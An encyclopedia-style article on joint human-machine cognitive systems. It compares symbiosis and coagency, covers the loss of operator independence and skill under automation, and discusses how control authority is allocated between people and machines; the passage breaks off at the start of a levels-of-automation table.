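# Hybrid agency in joint human-machine systems: symbiosis, coagency, and the loss of independence and skill

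## What is a joint cognitive system?

A joint cognitive system is a set of people and machines that researchers treat as one unit because together they keep some process under control. Two pilots and an autopilot holding an airliner on course form such a system, and so do the operators and computers in a power station's control room. The psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods introduced the idea in the early 1980s as the centre of a new field, cognitive systems engineering. The field grew out of human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and its researchers have mostly looked at work where mistakes are dangerous. Philosophers ask the related question of whether a person and a machine can act as one agent. The idea also bears on the practical worry that people who work with capable machines become less able to work without them.

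Automation is technology doing work that a person used to do or could have done. People on the same project may use the word differently. An engineer, for example, may mean repeatable performance without an operator. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), guidance from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, recommends the word "technology" instead. Agency is the capacity to start something and steer it towards an end. The same guidance uses Woods and Hollnagel's definition of skill as "the ability to adapt behaviour in changing circumstances to pursue goals". By that standard, a pianist who can play one piece at one tempo has a routine rather than a skill, unless she can also cope when the pedal sticks. Independence is the ability to do a task acceptably well without the machine when necessary. A driver who follows satellite navigation every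 day has kept her independence if she can still cross the city when her phone dies, even if it takes her ten minutes longer.

### Control as the defining feature

A woman cutting a shape out of paper with scissors watches the line, turns the sheet with one hand and shortens her strokes near a corner, while the blades provide the cutting edge that her fingers lack. When the cut strays, she brings it back. For Hollnagel and Woods, this correcting matters more than the finished shape. The product is a poor sign of control, because a toddler with scissors also produces pieces of paper, and a tightrope walker, who is in control at every step, produces nothing.

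In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), they defined a cognitive system as one that can use experience to change its behaviour in pursuit of "specific anti-entropic ends". Bade (2008) quotes the definition in full in *Cognitive systems*, a review of their work. Entropy is a measure of disorder in physics, and things left alone tend to become more disordered. A garden becomes overgrown, for example, and an aircraft with no pilot or autopilot drifts off its heading. An anti-entropic end is a state of order that a system has to keep restoring, so a cognitive system learns from what happens and uses what it has learned to stay in control of what it does.

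An ordinary thermostat does not meet this definition. It creates a kind of order by holding a room at a steady temperature, but it fails the requirement about experience because it responds in its tenth winter exactly as it did in its first. Later in the same book, Hollnagel and Woods use a looser phrase, "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior" (quoted in Sanderson's *Understanding Cognitive Work*, 2017), which would include the thermostat.

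Their 1983 definition, which Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) reproduce in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, required a cognitive system to manipulate symbols, use knowledge about itself and the world to plan, and be able to see a problem in more than one way. Most of these requirements concern internal processes. The later definition omits those processes and describes only what the system does, so it can cover systems built very differently. Baxter, in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, counts most living organisms, some machines and whole organisations as cognitive systems.

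A cognitive system becomes joint when it works together with another cognitive system, an object or, on Sanderson's account, a rule. Baxter notes that a person alone is therefore not a joint cognitive system, but a person using a tool is, and so are two people working together. This definition is so broad that it includes a woman using scissors, and it is hard to think of a job it excludes. In practice, researchers narrow the field by choosing cases with at least one of three features that Baxter lists: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the tool behaves partly unpredictably, or events move at their own pace, so that time runs short. An airliner in trouble has all three features, and this test rules out the scissors because they have none.

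In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues treated two pilots, the automation and the aircraft's technical systems as one joint cognitive system. They analysed twelve airline crews in a simulated Boeing 747 and ten in a simulated Airbus A330. In the Boeing scenario, a wind change during the approach forced the crew to break off the landing. The autopilot then stopped following the heading the crew had set. During the climb, birds hit the aircraft, one engine failed and two more began to surge. In the Airbus scenario, an engine overheated, and lightning then left the automatic thrust control working only in certain modes, a fault that no manual described.

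To assess how far each crew and its aircraft stayed in control, the researchers used a model from the 2005 book that treats control as a loop. The crew's understanding of the situation leads to actions, the actions and outside disturbances produce events, and the events change the understanding. Control is "strategic" when there is plenty of time and the crew bases its actions on predictions. As control declines, it becomes "tactical", then "opportunistic", and finally "scrambled", when time has run out and the crew chooses actions almost at random.

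Industry experts had listed seven things that a crew should do about the engine trouble after the bird strike. One crew alternated between evaluating and acting, and then recapped. The researchers placed its control between tactical and strategic, and it did five of the seven. Another crew discussed the engines at length without deciding anything. Its control was partly scrambled, and it did two. But control mode matched performance only loosely, as one tactical crew and one opportunistic crew did four each. Woltjer and colleagues compared only nine crews for this part of the study, chosen from around the higher and lower ends of the experts' scores, and members of the research team judged the control modes themselves. The study is better evidence that one can describe control in a joint system than that a particular mode of control causes good flying.

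The Boeing scenario shows why the definition leaves out internal structure. When the autopilot stopped holding the heading, a pilot could take over from it and steer by hand, so the system as a whole could still hold its course. In an early paper, Hollnagel and Lind had already described the problem of control in terms that apply whether a human operator, a computer or the two together make the decisions.

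Memory can be spread out in the same way. In *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins argued that we should view the whole flight deck as a cognitive system. In his best-known example, pilots look up the speeds they must fly on a reference card, set movable markers on an instrument, and then compare a needle with a marker. Hutchins writes, in a passage quoted in *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, that the cockpit's memory "is not made primarily of pilot memory". An analyst would learn little about how reliably the aircraft flies at the right speed by testing only the pilots' recall, or about the pilots' recall by testing only the cockpit as a whole.

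### Where the system ends

Even if control defines the system, the analyst still has to decide what to include, and that depends on what the analyst wants to find out. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation (2022), an analyst studying how pilots deal with each other and with their aircraft draws the boundary around the aircraft and treats everything outside it as environment. To study the text messages that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange by data link, the analyst has to widen the boundary, so the controller is now part of the system.

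Harris (2013) recounts in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations* that Hollnagel compared the boundaries of joint cognitive systems to the skins of an onion. One pilot and the controls form a joint cognitive system. That system is part of a larger one, the crew and the aircraft, which is itself part of a larger one that includes the airline and air traffic control. The definition is recursive, since it applies again at each layer, and no layer is the true one.

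New technology can also move the boundary of a joint system. In *Flight decks and free flight*, Hollnagel (2007) considered a plan to replace managed flight, in which controllers direct traffic from the ground, with "free flight", in which crews choose more of their own route. He thought free flight would change who belongs to which joint system and what each system has to control, both on the ground and in the air. Researchers had already asked how free flight would affect pilots, but Hollnagel thought they had to understand these changes before they could say much about pilots' performance.

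Analysts can redraw the boundaries of a joint cognitive system, but a boundary that suits one question may exclude the answer to another. For example, a study limited to the cockpit can show that a pilot rarely flies by hand, but it will miss the training budget or company policy that explains why.

### Origins of the field

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators struggled to work out what was happening inside it. Researchers at Denmark's Risø laboratory, including Hollnagel, were soon analysing incident reports and simulator recordings from nuclear plants, and Sanderson traces many of the field's methods to that work. Hollnagel and Woods named the approach in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999). Earlier studies of people and machines had mostly dealt with physical and physiological questions, such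 as whether an operator could reach a lever or read a dial. Hollnagel and Woods focused instead on planning and understanding. They argued that an operator works with some model of the machine, and that the machine's design contains an image of the operator, which designers have to match to the real operator.

Two books followed, a theoretical volume in 2005 with Hollnagel as its main author and a volume of cases in 2006 led by Woods. In the first, they described three pressures that had shaped their thinking. First, workplaces that combine people and technology were growing more complex. Second, organisations were using new technology clumsily, which caused new failures; Baxter cites Three Mile Island as an example. Third, psychologists commonly described the mind as an information processor that takes in a signal, works on it and puts out a response, one step after another. Hollnagel and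 Woods objected that a model that starts with the arrival of a signal leaves out how people at work look for information, which depends on what they have just done and what they expect next.

These commitments imply that human and machine act together as parts of one system, which is the point researchers in the field stress most. Hollnagel and Woods call this coagency, and contrast it with two separate parties exchanging signals.

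### Why a machine does not simply replace a person

They opposed the view that when a machine takes over part of a job, the rest of the job stays the same and the person has less to do. Hollnagel and Dekker call the assumption behind this view the substitution principle: a new device is neutral and has only the effects its designers intended. The familiar lists of what people do better and what machines do better depend on the same assumption. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that substitution works where parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. A light bulb, for example, can be replaced without redesigning the lamp. But people and machines at work do interact, so a change to one alters what the other has to do.

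Even pencil and paper have this effect, as Harris explains with long division. Someone doing the division in their head runs out of room to hold the intermediate figures. On paper that limit disappears, and the task instead requires remembering the procedure and carrying it out accurately. The change is larger on the flight deck, where two pilots, with automation and more help from the ground, now do a job that once took four people. They spend less of their time on minute-to-minute flying and navigation and more on managing the crew and the automation.

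New equipment sometimes creates work that nobody planned. Hollnagel and Dekker describe anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to prepare the display before each operation by plugging in the cables, labelling the channels, zeroing the sensors, assigning the channels to a particular window and calling up that window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

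The Boeing 737 MAX is a much graver case. Boeing added software meant to reduce the differences between the MAX and earlier versions, and insisted that pilots of the earlier versions needed no new training. Pilots did not know the software existed. In two fatal accidents it forced the nose down, and the crews had had no chance to learn how to respond.

Cases like these show that substitution can fail badly, but not how often it does, because machines that take over a task without trouble are rarely written up. IFATCA goes beyond this evidence when it maintains that human operators will always have to stay in control, and its members' jobs are at stake. Woods took a more measured view in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). He accepted that an automated decision system is a reasonable answer when the problem is a dangerous environment. He objected to building a machine just because human experts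 make mistakes, without first asking which part of their work goes wrong.

Woods illustrated the objection with an imagined computer consultant of a kind that engineers were then trying to build. It prompts the user for data and gives a diagnosis, and its designers judge it by how often the diagnosis is right. The person now has two new jobs, supplying the data and catching bad answers, even though the machine has nominally replaced the expert. The designers have given little thought to either job. Woods proposed judging the human and the machine together, by whether they do better than either could alone. He warned that a badly designed pair may do worse than the machine by itself.

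### A better pair and a weaker person

Woods's test measures only the performance of the pair, which is sensible for a hospital or an airline that wants correct diagnoses and safe flights. But the definition of a joint cognitive system allows the pair to improve while the human gets worse. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of every 100 tumours alone and 88 with the help of a program. Ten years later the program is better and together they find 94, but the radiologist alone finds only 70. Nobody would notice this decline without testing the radiologist without the program.

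Woods recognized in 1985 that catching a machine's errors takes expertise, which people acquire by doing the work that the machine now does. He asked what determines whether the user of such a machine can develop or keep that expertise. In the example, the radiologist's loss of skill would lower the joint score only when the program misses a tumour that she would once have caught, and such cases become rarer as the program improves. Woltjer and colleagues describe the same pattern in the cockpit, where reliable automation has brought many safety benefits but has left crews with little exposure to surprises.

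## How does symbiosis differ from coagency?

Symbiosis and coagency are two ways of describing people and machines that work closely together. In biology, symbiosis is a close, lasting association between two unlike organisms that may benefit both, benefit only one, or harm one. Engineers who use the term usually ask what each partner contributes and whether either could manage alone. Researchers who use "coagency" treat human and machine as parts of one system and ask how well that system performs. Both terms fit a radiologist who has read scans with the same program for ten years, but someone who describes the pair as a symbiosis is more likely to ask how well she would read scans without the program.

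### Licklider and the fig tree

The idea of a symbiosis between people and computers goes back to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) begins with the fig tree. The tree can reproduce only with the help of one kind of insect, which depends on the tree for food because its larva lives and feeds inside the tree's ovary. Licklider wrote that no such partnership yet existed between human brains and computers, but he hoped they would come to work together as closely.

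Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems as well as solve them. Computers of the time could deal only with problems that someone had specified completely in advance, and they stopped if an unforeseen alternative came up. He wanted people to be able to work by trial and error while the computer turned up flaws in their reasoning. He also wanted answers fast enough to be useful, and gave the example of a commander whose battle would be over before the computer could help direct it. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to try out in simulation.

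Licklider based part of his case on a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of how he spent the hours he regarded as devoted to technical work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. At one point he had to compare six sets of results on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on according to how much clerical labour it would take.

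This was one man's diary, and Licklider himself called the sample inadequate. It also recorded only how he spent his time. Someone who spends an afternoon converting other people's figures may learn which experiments to trust, and a count of hours would not show that. Licklider treated the 85 per cent as preparation that a machine could do better. If some of it was also training, people who handed it to a machine would lose that training, and his record could not show the loss.

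In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses, and judge the results. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test the model against data, run simulations, and plot the graphs. It would also make simple statistical assessments of possible courses of action and play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern recognition, doing as much of both as was worthwhile. He divided the work this way because people are flexible and can do many things at once, though slowly and with errors, whereas computers are fast and accurate but perform only a few elementary operations at a time. His scheme is close to the lists of human and machine strengths that Hollnagel and Dekker criticise.

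But Licklider did not think the two contributions would always be separable. Suppose a person and a computer both recall relevant earlier cases, and the computer then suggests the course of action the person already favoured. It would be hard to say afterwards which of them made the decision.

People would also handle very unlikely situations and fill the gaps when the computer had no suitable routine. Licklider pointed out that the combined probability of these unlikely situations is often too large to neglect. The fig tree comparison fits poorly here because the tree never has to manage without its insect, while people must sometimes take over from the computer. Licklider's partnership therefore depends on people keeping some ability to work alone, even though it takes most of the routine work away from them.

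### What Licklider did not count as symbiosis

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. One is the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he credited to North. Here the human operator supplies the initiative and direction and decides what counts as success, while the machinery only extends the operator's arm or eye. A woman cutting paper with scissors would be an example. Licklider did not consider this a case of two unlike organisms living together, because the human is the only organism involved.

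In the other arrangement, engineers set out to build a fully automatic system, fail to automate some of the functions, and leave those to people. Licklider thought North might call these systems "humanly extended machines". The people in them are there "more to help than to be helped". A parcel-sorting machine, for example, may need a worker beside it all day to pull out the parcels that jam, but only because nobody has managed to build a machine that clears its own jams.

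Symbiosis falls between these arrangements because each partner makes a substantial contribution that the other cannot easily match. It also requires a close partnership, which for Licklider depended largely on response time and language. He wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague whose abilities complement their own. The computers of 1960 were too fast and too expensive to sit idle between one person's requests, so he expected many users to share each machine. He pictured "thinking centers" that, in 10 or 15 years, would combine a library with a computer and serve people over leased lines.

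Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would do most of the thinking in the distant future, and a program was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar mistakes. A group studying the US Air Force's research needs had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Similarly, he expected humans to control the goals "at least in the early years".

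The length of this interim greatly affects human skill. If it lasts 10 years, people who trained before it began can keep their skills throughout, but if it lasts 500, each new generation has to learn those skills while machines are already doing the work.

### Which partner benefits

Both partners gain in Licklider's example, but the biological term does not require that. Inga, Ruess and colleagues (2021), in *Human-machine Symbiosis*, trace the term to de Bary, who used it in 1879 for two organisms of different species living together. A tapeworm and its host are symbiotic in this sense.

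Flemisch and Baltzer (2022) point out in *Are Rider-Horse or Centaurs intelligent Human Systems Integration?* that engineers have mostly borrowed only the favourable meaning of symbiosis. They restore the biologists' distinctions between mutualism, in which both partners benefit, commensalism, in which one benefits and the other is unaffected, and parasitism, in which one benefits at the other's expense. An association can change from one kind to another. For example, Flemisch and Baltzer class the relationship between trees and early humans who made spears from wood as commensalism. It became mutualism when people later planted trees to supply wood for weapons.

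It can also change for the worse. Flemisch and Baltzer mention several relationships with technology that could become harmful: people falling in love with chatbots, smartphone users whose data others exploit, and people addicted to video games, to whom companies sell extra equipment or playing time. They want designers to aim for mutualism, or at least for arrangements that benefit the humans involved.

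The comparison with biology is strained here. A tapeworm gets food from its host, but it is hard to say what a video game gets from a player. The company selling the game profits, so "parasitic" describes a relationship between the player and the company. Loss of skill may not involve a parasite at all. If the radiologist gets worse at reading scans alone while the program helps her find more tumours, her patients benefit and nobody has exploited her. The classification has no obvious place for cases in which the human gains in one way and loses in another.

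### Horse and rider, or centaur

Flemisch and Baltzer's other distinction, between reversible and non-reversible symbiosis, fits the radiologist better. They compare reversible symbiosis, in which people can still do the task without the machine, to a rider on a horse, who can get off and walk. They compare non-reversible symbiosis to a centaur, the creature of Greek myth with a human head and a horse's body, because neither part could live or act without the other.

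This differs from the usual meaning of "centaur" in chess, which is a human player teamed with a computer. Most such players could still play without the computer, though less well, so they are riders by Flemisch and Baltzer's definition.

Flemisch and Baltzer use a diagram to explain how a symbiosis becomes non-reversible, with humans, sheep and cold weather as the example. The diagram starts with two separate systems. The human keeps warm with body hair (function F11), and the sheep keeps warm with wool (function F21). Both functions deal with the same environmental condition, the cold (C1).

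The human then begins to wear wool, so that F21 protects both partners. From this point the diagram shows two possible outcomes:

- F21 replaces F11 completely. The combined system is still well protected from the cold, but it now contains only one function where there used to be two. If the partners separate, at least one of them can no longer keep warm.
- F11 survives. The human relies mainly on F21, but the boundary between the two systems is intact and F11 is available if the wool is lost.

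Flemisch and Baltzer think that humans followed the first path and lost their fur as they wore more clothes. They offer no evidence for this order, and humans may have lost their fur first. The example still makes the mechanism clear. The human in wool is equally warm in both outcomes, and an observer could tell the outcomes apart only by removing the wool.

In the radiologist's case, F11 is her own ability to find tumours and F21 is the program's. Over the ten years, her F11 weakened but did not disappear. Flemisch and Baltzer allow for such cases by calling some systems partially reversible. One of their examples is satellite navigation, which finds routes better than many people can, though research on navigation aids suggests that using it too much may weaken people's own ability to navigate. Another is a driving system that helps keep the car in its lane by applying a weaker or stronger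 force. They expected the spread of such systems to raise questions about drivers' skill.

How much a loss matters depends on whether anyone will need the skill again. Flemisch and Baltzer note that people once had to ride horses to travel, but riding is now a sport because easier transport is available. Losing the ability to navigate could do much more harm if an enemy jams the navigation system, and they call reversibility in military systems a matter of life and death. They do not treat every non-reversible symbiosis as a mistake. People in cold climates depend on clothes, and few would want to give them up to become independent.

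The diagram does not specify how quickly the human has to recover the function. A pilot who could fly well by hand after three weeks in a simulator has not lost the skill permanently, but he is no use as a backup if the autopilot fails on today's flight. An airline planning its training and a passenger on that flight could reasonably disagree about whether the pilot's relationship with the autopilot is reversible.

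The diagram also begins with a human who already has the function. A trainee radiologist who has used the program since her first day may never have developed an F11. If so, taking the program away would not restore her ability to read scans alone, because she never had it. Flemisch and Baltzer call their paper a first sketch and use it to separate the possible outcomes rather than to measure how often each happens.

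### Symbiosis as the highest form of collaboration

Inga and colleagues give symbiosis a more demanding definition. They write about people and machines in physical contact, such as a patient wearing an exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves with the body. They order such systems by closeness. In coexistence, human and machine share a workplace but do separate tasks. In cooperation, they have a common goal and the machine assists, as when a hand-held drill displays the angle and depth of the hole. In collaboration, they also communicate through touch, and their roles can change during the work. Symbiosis is the highest stage, which they describe along four dimensions.

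The first dimension is the task, which the partners share at the level of decisions as well as movements. The second is interaction. Each partner has an internal picture of what both partners intend and how each affects the environment, which lets them coordinate closely. The third is performance, with the pair achieving more than the sum of what each partner could achieve alone. The fourth is experience, which applies only to the human and includes becoming absorbed in the work, accepting the machine, feeling in control of one's actions, and feeling that the machine is part of one's body.

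Unaided performance is not one of the four dimensions, so a worker and an exoskeleton could do very well on all of them even if the worker could no longer lift anything without it. Inga and colleagues would call that an ideal symbiosis, while Flemisch and Baltzer would call it a centaur. Inga and colleagues define symbiosis to include high performance and a good experience. Their definition therefore excludes harmful associations, which biologists would count as symbiosis. It also accepts partnerships that last only a short time.

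Inga and colleagues want the human and the machine to have a symmetric relationship to the task, with neither always in charge. They argue that a machine that always follows the human is a bad design when the machine has more information. But they think the human should still be able to switch the whole system off. This safeguard is most useful to people who can manage without the machine, since a patient who cannot stand without the exoskeleton would lose the ability to stand by switching it off.

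### The hybrid agent

Some researchers who design factory work treat the symbiotic pair as a single "hybrid agent". They define an agent as something that pursues a goal, takes in its surroundings, decides on a plan, carries it out, and changes the plan when it is not working. A person may lose some of these abilities under a heavy workload, and a machine may lose some when a fault on the production line calls for improvisation. A hybrid agent is a human and a machine that together can still do all these things when neither could alone.

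A worker near the end of her shift might be assembling a product she does not know well. Sensors register signs of overload, and the system begins to guide her through the steps and check her work. When she has recovered, it reduces the help. The amount of help is supposed to follow her condition and growing skill, so designers would not fix it in advance. A novice would get detailed instructions at first and fewer later.

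A system that withdrew help as the worker improved could support learning, but it could also hide a decline in her skill. If she got worse, the sensors would register a greater need, the system would help more, and the factory would turn out as many good products as before. The outcome would depend on whether anyone had set the system to protect her skill or only to keep up production. The researchers presented the hybrid agent as a vision for future factories that includes both aims.

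In a 2005 book that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods had already given a reason to doubt machines that adapt to their users. They argued that people adapt well to each other because each person is a good model of the other. They thought machines were not good models of people, and so expected adaptation to succeed only in narrow, well-understood kinds of work. Assembly-line work may be narrow enough. Their objection also loses force as machines become better at modeling people than they were in 2005.

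### Why Hollnagel and Woods replaced "interaction"

Human-machine interaction is usually pictured as a person and a machine with an interface between them. Hollnagel and Woods thought this picture caused many of their field's theoretical difficulties. In their view, researchers separate the human from the machine, then need an interface to reconnect them, and end up studying that connection. They ask, for example, whether a display is easy to read, when they should ask whether the human and machine together can keep the process under control. Hollnagel and Woods proposed starting with the pair and what it does, and they used the term "coagency" to mark this change.

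The difference affects which hazards researchers consider when robots work beside people in factories. Adriaensen and colleagues (2022) found that safety research on these robots concentrated on collisions. In one review that they cite, 40.3 per cent of the coverage concerned ways to avoid contact, and another 23.9 per cent concerned ways to detect contact and limit the harm. These priorities are natural if the worker and the robot are seen as two bodies in the same space. Adriaensen and colleagues instead take coagency as their unit of analysis, which brings in other hazards. For instance, the worker may misunderstand which mode the robot is in and so wrongly predict its next action, a danger that a calculation of the robot's speed and force would not reveal.

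Coagency does not imply that the machine has intentions. A woman and her scissors are a joint cognitive system, even though scissors have no intentions. According to Bade, Hollnagel and Woods thought it practical to describe cognitive systems as having a purpose, and in a joint system that purpose is often the human's. An organisation may have purposes of its own. Philosophers of action disagree about whether a human and a machine can literally act as one agent.

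The idea was less new than the word for it. Norros and Salo (2009), in *Design of joint systems*, point out that others had already described human and technology as a functional unity. They think the idea became attractive when designers turned from single products to environments full of computers. They also object that Hollnagel and Woods concentrate on the relationship between human and technology. Norros and Salo want the joint system to include the environment and the activity that gives the work its purpose. On their view, a study of a nurse and an infusion pump should also cover the ward and the care of the patient.

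Hollnagel and Woods could reply that an analyst is free to draw a wider boundary that includes the ward. But the analyst could also leave the ward out, which Norros and Salo would not allow.

Another difficulty with treating the pair as a whole is that someone still has to work out what the human is doing inside it. Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, accept that a human-machine system's performance can't be understood by studying its parts in isolation, but they reintroduce interaction at what they call the "joints" of the system. They observe that operators now often work with several automated systems at once, some of which do not communicate with each other, and that control may pass between human and machine during the work.

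In Lundberg and Johansson's method, an analyst marks on a timeline the moments when the operator can learn something about the process, decide what to do, or act on it. For example, when two aircraft need the same runway, the controller has to notice the conflict, choose which aircraft goes first and give the instruction before it is too late. They tried the method on an episode from a simulated control tower and on a planned system for managing drone traffic.

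A record like this could help detect a loss of independence early. If a controller used to decide the order of landings and now only approves the computer's order, the traffic may flow as well as before. The timeline would show the change in her role, and someone could then test whether she can still decide the order herself.

### How coagency can breed dependence

Hollnagel and Woods did not assume that acting together with machines would keep people capable. They distinguished between technology that works as an amplifier and technology that works as an interpreter. An amplifier extends what operators can do while they remain in touch with the process. A doctor using a stethoscope, for instance, still listens to the heart. An interpreter stands between the operator and the process and handles all communication between them. If the doctor instead reads "abnormal rhythm" on a screen, what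 she knows about the heart depends on what the screen shows.

They warned that people who work through an interpreter may acquire only shallow knowledge tied to the display. In a passage that Bade quotes, they add that people are more likely to rely on a computer as an interpreter when its functions are more advanced. They aimed to design amplifiers. Their warning is an argument about how such arrangements work, not a finding about how often they cause harm, but it comes from the people who made coagency central to their field.

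They had a related worry about easy-to-use software. A menu with a few choices simplifies work in the situations its designer expected, but it forces people to behave like automata because they can do only what the menu offers. It also gives them little chance to explore how the system works or invent another way to do the job. If skill is the ability to adapt when circumstances change, an operator who spends years choosing from menus gets little practice at it.

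The doctor with the stethoscope and the doctor with the screen are both in coagency with their equipment. With that equipment, the two might diagnose heart conditions equally well. During a power cut, though, only the doctor who has been listening to hearts is likely to manage with a borrowed stethoscope.

### The two ideas compared

Researchers have not settled on one use of either word. Inga and colleagues found no clear consensus on what human-machine symbiosis means or what produces it. The announcement of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, similarly described a lack of understanding of how it emerges and which theories underlie it. Some authors use "symbiosis" almost as a synonym for cooperation. The researchers who write about hybrid agents in effect treat it as a form of coagency, since they describe the symbiotic partners as a single agent. The use of "coagency"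 also varies. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, for example, has applied it to road traffic, where the main question is how drivers and automated cars should divide authority.

Hollnagel and Woods contrast coagency with interaction, while Flemisch and Baltzer contrast symbiosis with cooperation, which they say usually refers to direct and fairly short-term work together. Neither pair compares symbiosis with coagency, so the comparison in the table below is reconstructed from what they and others have written about each idea separately.

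| | Symbiosis | Coagency |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Two unlike partners and the relationship between them | One joint system and how well it controls a process |
| Closeness | Close by definition and usually lasting, though Inga and colleagues accept short periods | No minimum; using a pair of scissors is enough |
| Separability | Varies from the rider, who can dismount, to the centaur, which cannot come apart | The analyst studies the parts together, whether or not they could work separately |
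| Who sets the goals | The human, at least at first, for Licklider; for Inga and colleagues neither partner is always in charge, but the human keeps the off switch | Often the human, whose purpose becomes that of the joint system; sometimes an organisation |
| What remains when one partner is removed | In a reversible symbiosis, a human who can still do the task; in a non-reversible one, a human who cannot | A different system, whose performance the analyst has to test separately |

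## Who should hold authority, the human or the machine, and when?

Even when a driver and a car are treated as one system, the car's designer has to decide which tasks each should do, such as braking. Engineers call this function allocation. The designer also has to decide whether this division can change during a drive, and whether the machine may ever change it without the driver's approval. Whoever has authority over a function decides how it is done and can carry out that decision.

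### Dividing the work in advance

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes three traditional ways to allocate functions between people and machines, as classified by the engineer William Rouse. Comparison allocation gives each function to whichever does it better. Leftover allocation automates everything engineers know how to automate and leaves the rest to people. Economic allocation is based on cost, so a company may keep a person in a job that a machine could do because the machine is more expensive.

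The best-known basis for comparing human and machine abilities is a list from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited.

| People did better | Machines of the time did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
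| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries are outdated, since machines now store far more than any person can. Not everyone agreed with the list at the time, either. Fitts credited machines with doing many things at once, but nine years later Licklider counted this among the strengths of people.

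Later critics complained that the list was too general and contained no numbers. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, pointed out that to use the list, designers need data about the particular situation, which they mostly don't have. He wanted to keep the facts about what people and machines do well but stop treating the two as competitors, because their abilities complement each other.

Leftover allocation, which gives people whatever tasks machines can't do, produces what Licklider called humanly extended machines, and operators may be unsure which functions they are responsible for. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) argues that automating whenever possible is a poor rule and may even harm people's capacity to respond. It also warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible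 for what happens.

A good division of work between human and machine can stop being good partway through a task. A pilot who flies better than the autopilot at the start of a shift may fly worse than it after ten hours on duty. On a normal flight, pilots usually control both direction and altitude during take-off, and may hand altitude to the automation in the climb. They often hand over both while cruising and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to assign each function permanently could automate both, neither, only direction or only altitude, and Inagaki considers none of these four options practical.

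### Changing the division during the work

Adaptive automation changes how tasks are divided between human and machine as circumstances change. Rouse traced the idea to a US Air Force-sponsored project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit, which began at the University of Illinois in 1974. The researchers found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Lists of human and machine strengths did not help them much, and they began to ask why a task that either partner could do acceptably should always belong to the same one.

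Switching control between human and machine on a fixed schedule does not make a system adaptive. Inagaki imagines a car in which the driver and the cruise control take turns managing the speed every 20 minutes. The driver gets some rest and some practice, but the cruise control might hand over just as the car ahead starts to brake.

Authority may switch between the human and the machine when a specified event occurs, such as an engine failure. This is the simplest method, but the same event may overload some operators and not others. Authority may instead switch in response to measurements of the operator, such as heart rate or pupil size. This method suits the individual better, but some people dislike constant monitoring, and the measurements may register an overload only after it has begun. A model of the operator can predict trouble earlier if it is accurate.

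*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Performance was about 0.35 standard deviations better with adaptive automation, which would put the average person using it ahead of roughly 64 per cent of the comparison group. Operators also reported a lower workload. Systems that responded to the operator's state did best, while those that stepped in after poor performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains. But Johnson included systems in which the human initiates the change in automation as well as those in which the machine does, so the overall figures cannot show that machines should have the authority to make that change.

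Frequent switching can itself disrupt performance, as very short cycles did in an experiment where control of a tracking task passed between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. IMMERSE's *Shared Autonomy*, a university demonstration, discourages switching with a penalty. Control passes from the AI to the human only when the AI's expected cost exceeds the human's by more than the penalty.

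### Sharing and trading

A human and a machine can also work on a function together. They can share control, with both acting at the same time, or trade it back and forth, with only one in control at any moment. De Winter credits Sheridan and Verplank with first addressing this choice, in 1978.

Sharing authority can extend what a person can do. Inagaki (2018), in *権限共有と権限委譲* ("Sharing and trading of authority"), gives the example of electronic stability control, which stops a skidding car by braking each wheel with a different force, something no driver could do with one brake pedal. Sharing can also reduce a person's effort, as when a lane-keeping system adds some force to the steering. Or it can divide the task, so that the driver steers while the car controls its speed.

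Trading raises the question of who starts the exchange. If the human does, she stays in command, but she has to notice that she needs help and find time to ask for it. Rouse thought people would often be unable to do this when they most needed help. Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

Inagaki reviews experiments with mixed results on whether the person or the computer should decide when to automate. In one, people managed their resources more efficiently if they could choose when to automate a tracking task. In another, when the workload could change abruptly, automation was less useful if people started it than if the computer did. Tired people were also less likely to turn on automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

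### Levels of automation

There are many arrangements between a machine that only advises and one that acts alone. Sheridan and Verplank put them on a ten-point scale, and Inagaki and two colleagues later added a level 6.5 for emergencies.

| Level | What the computer does |
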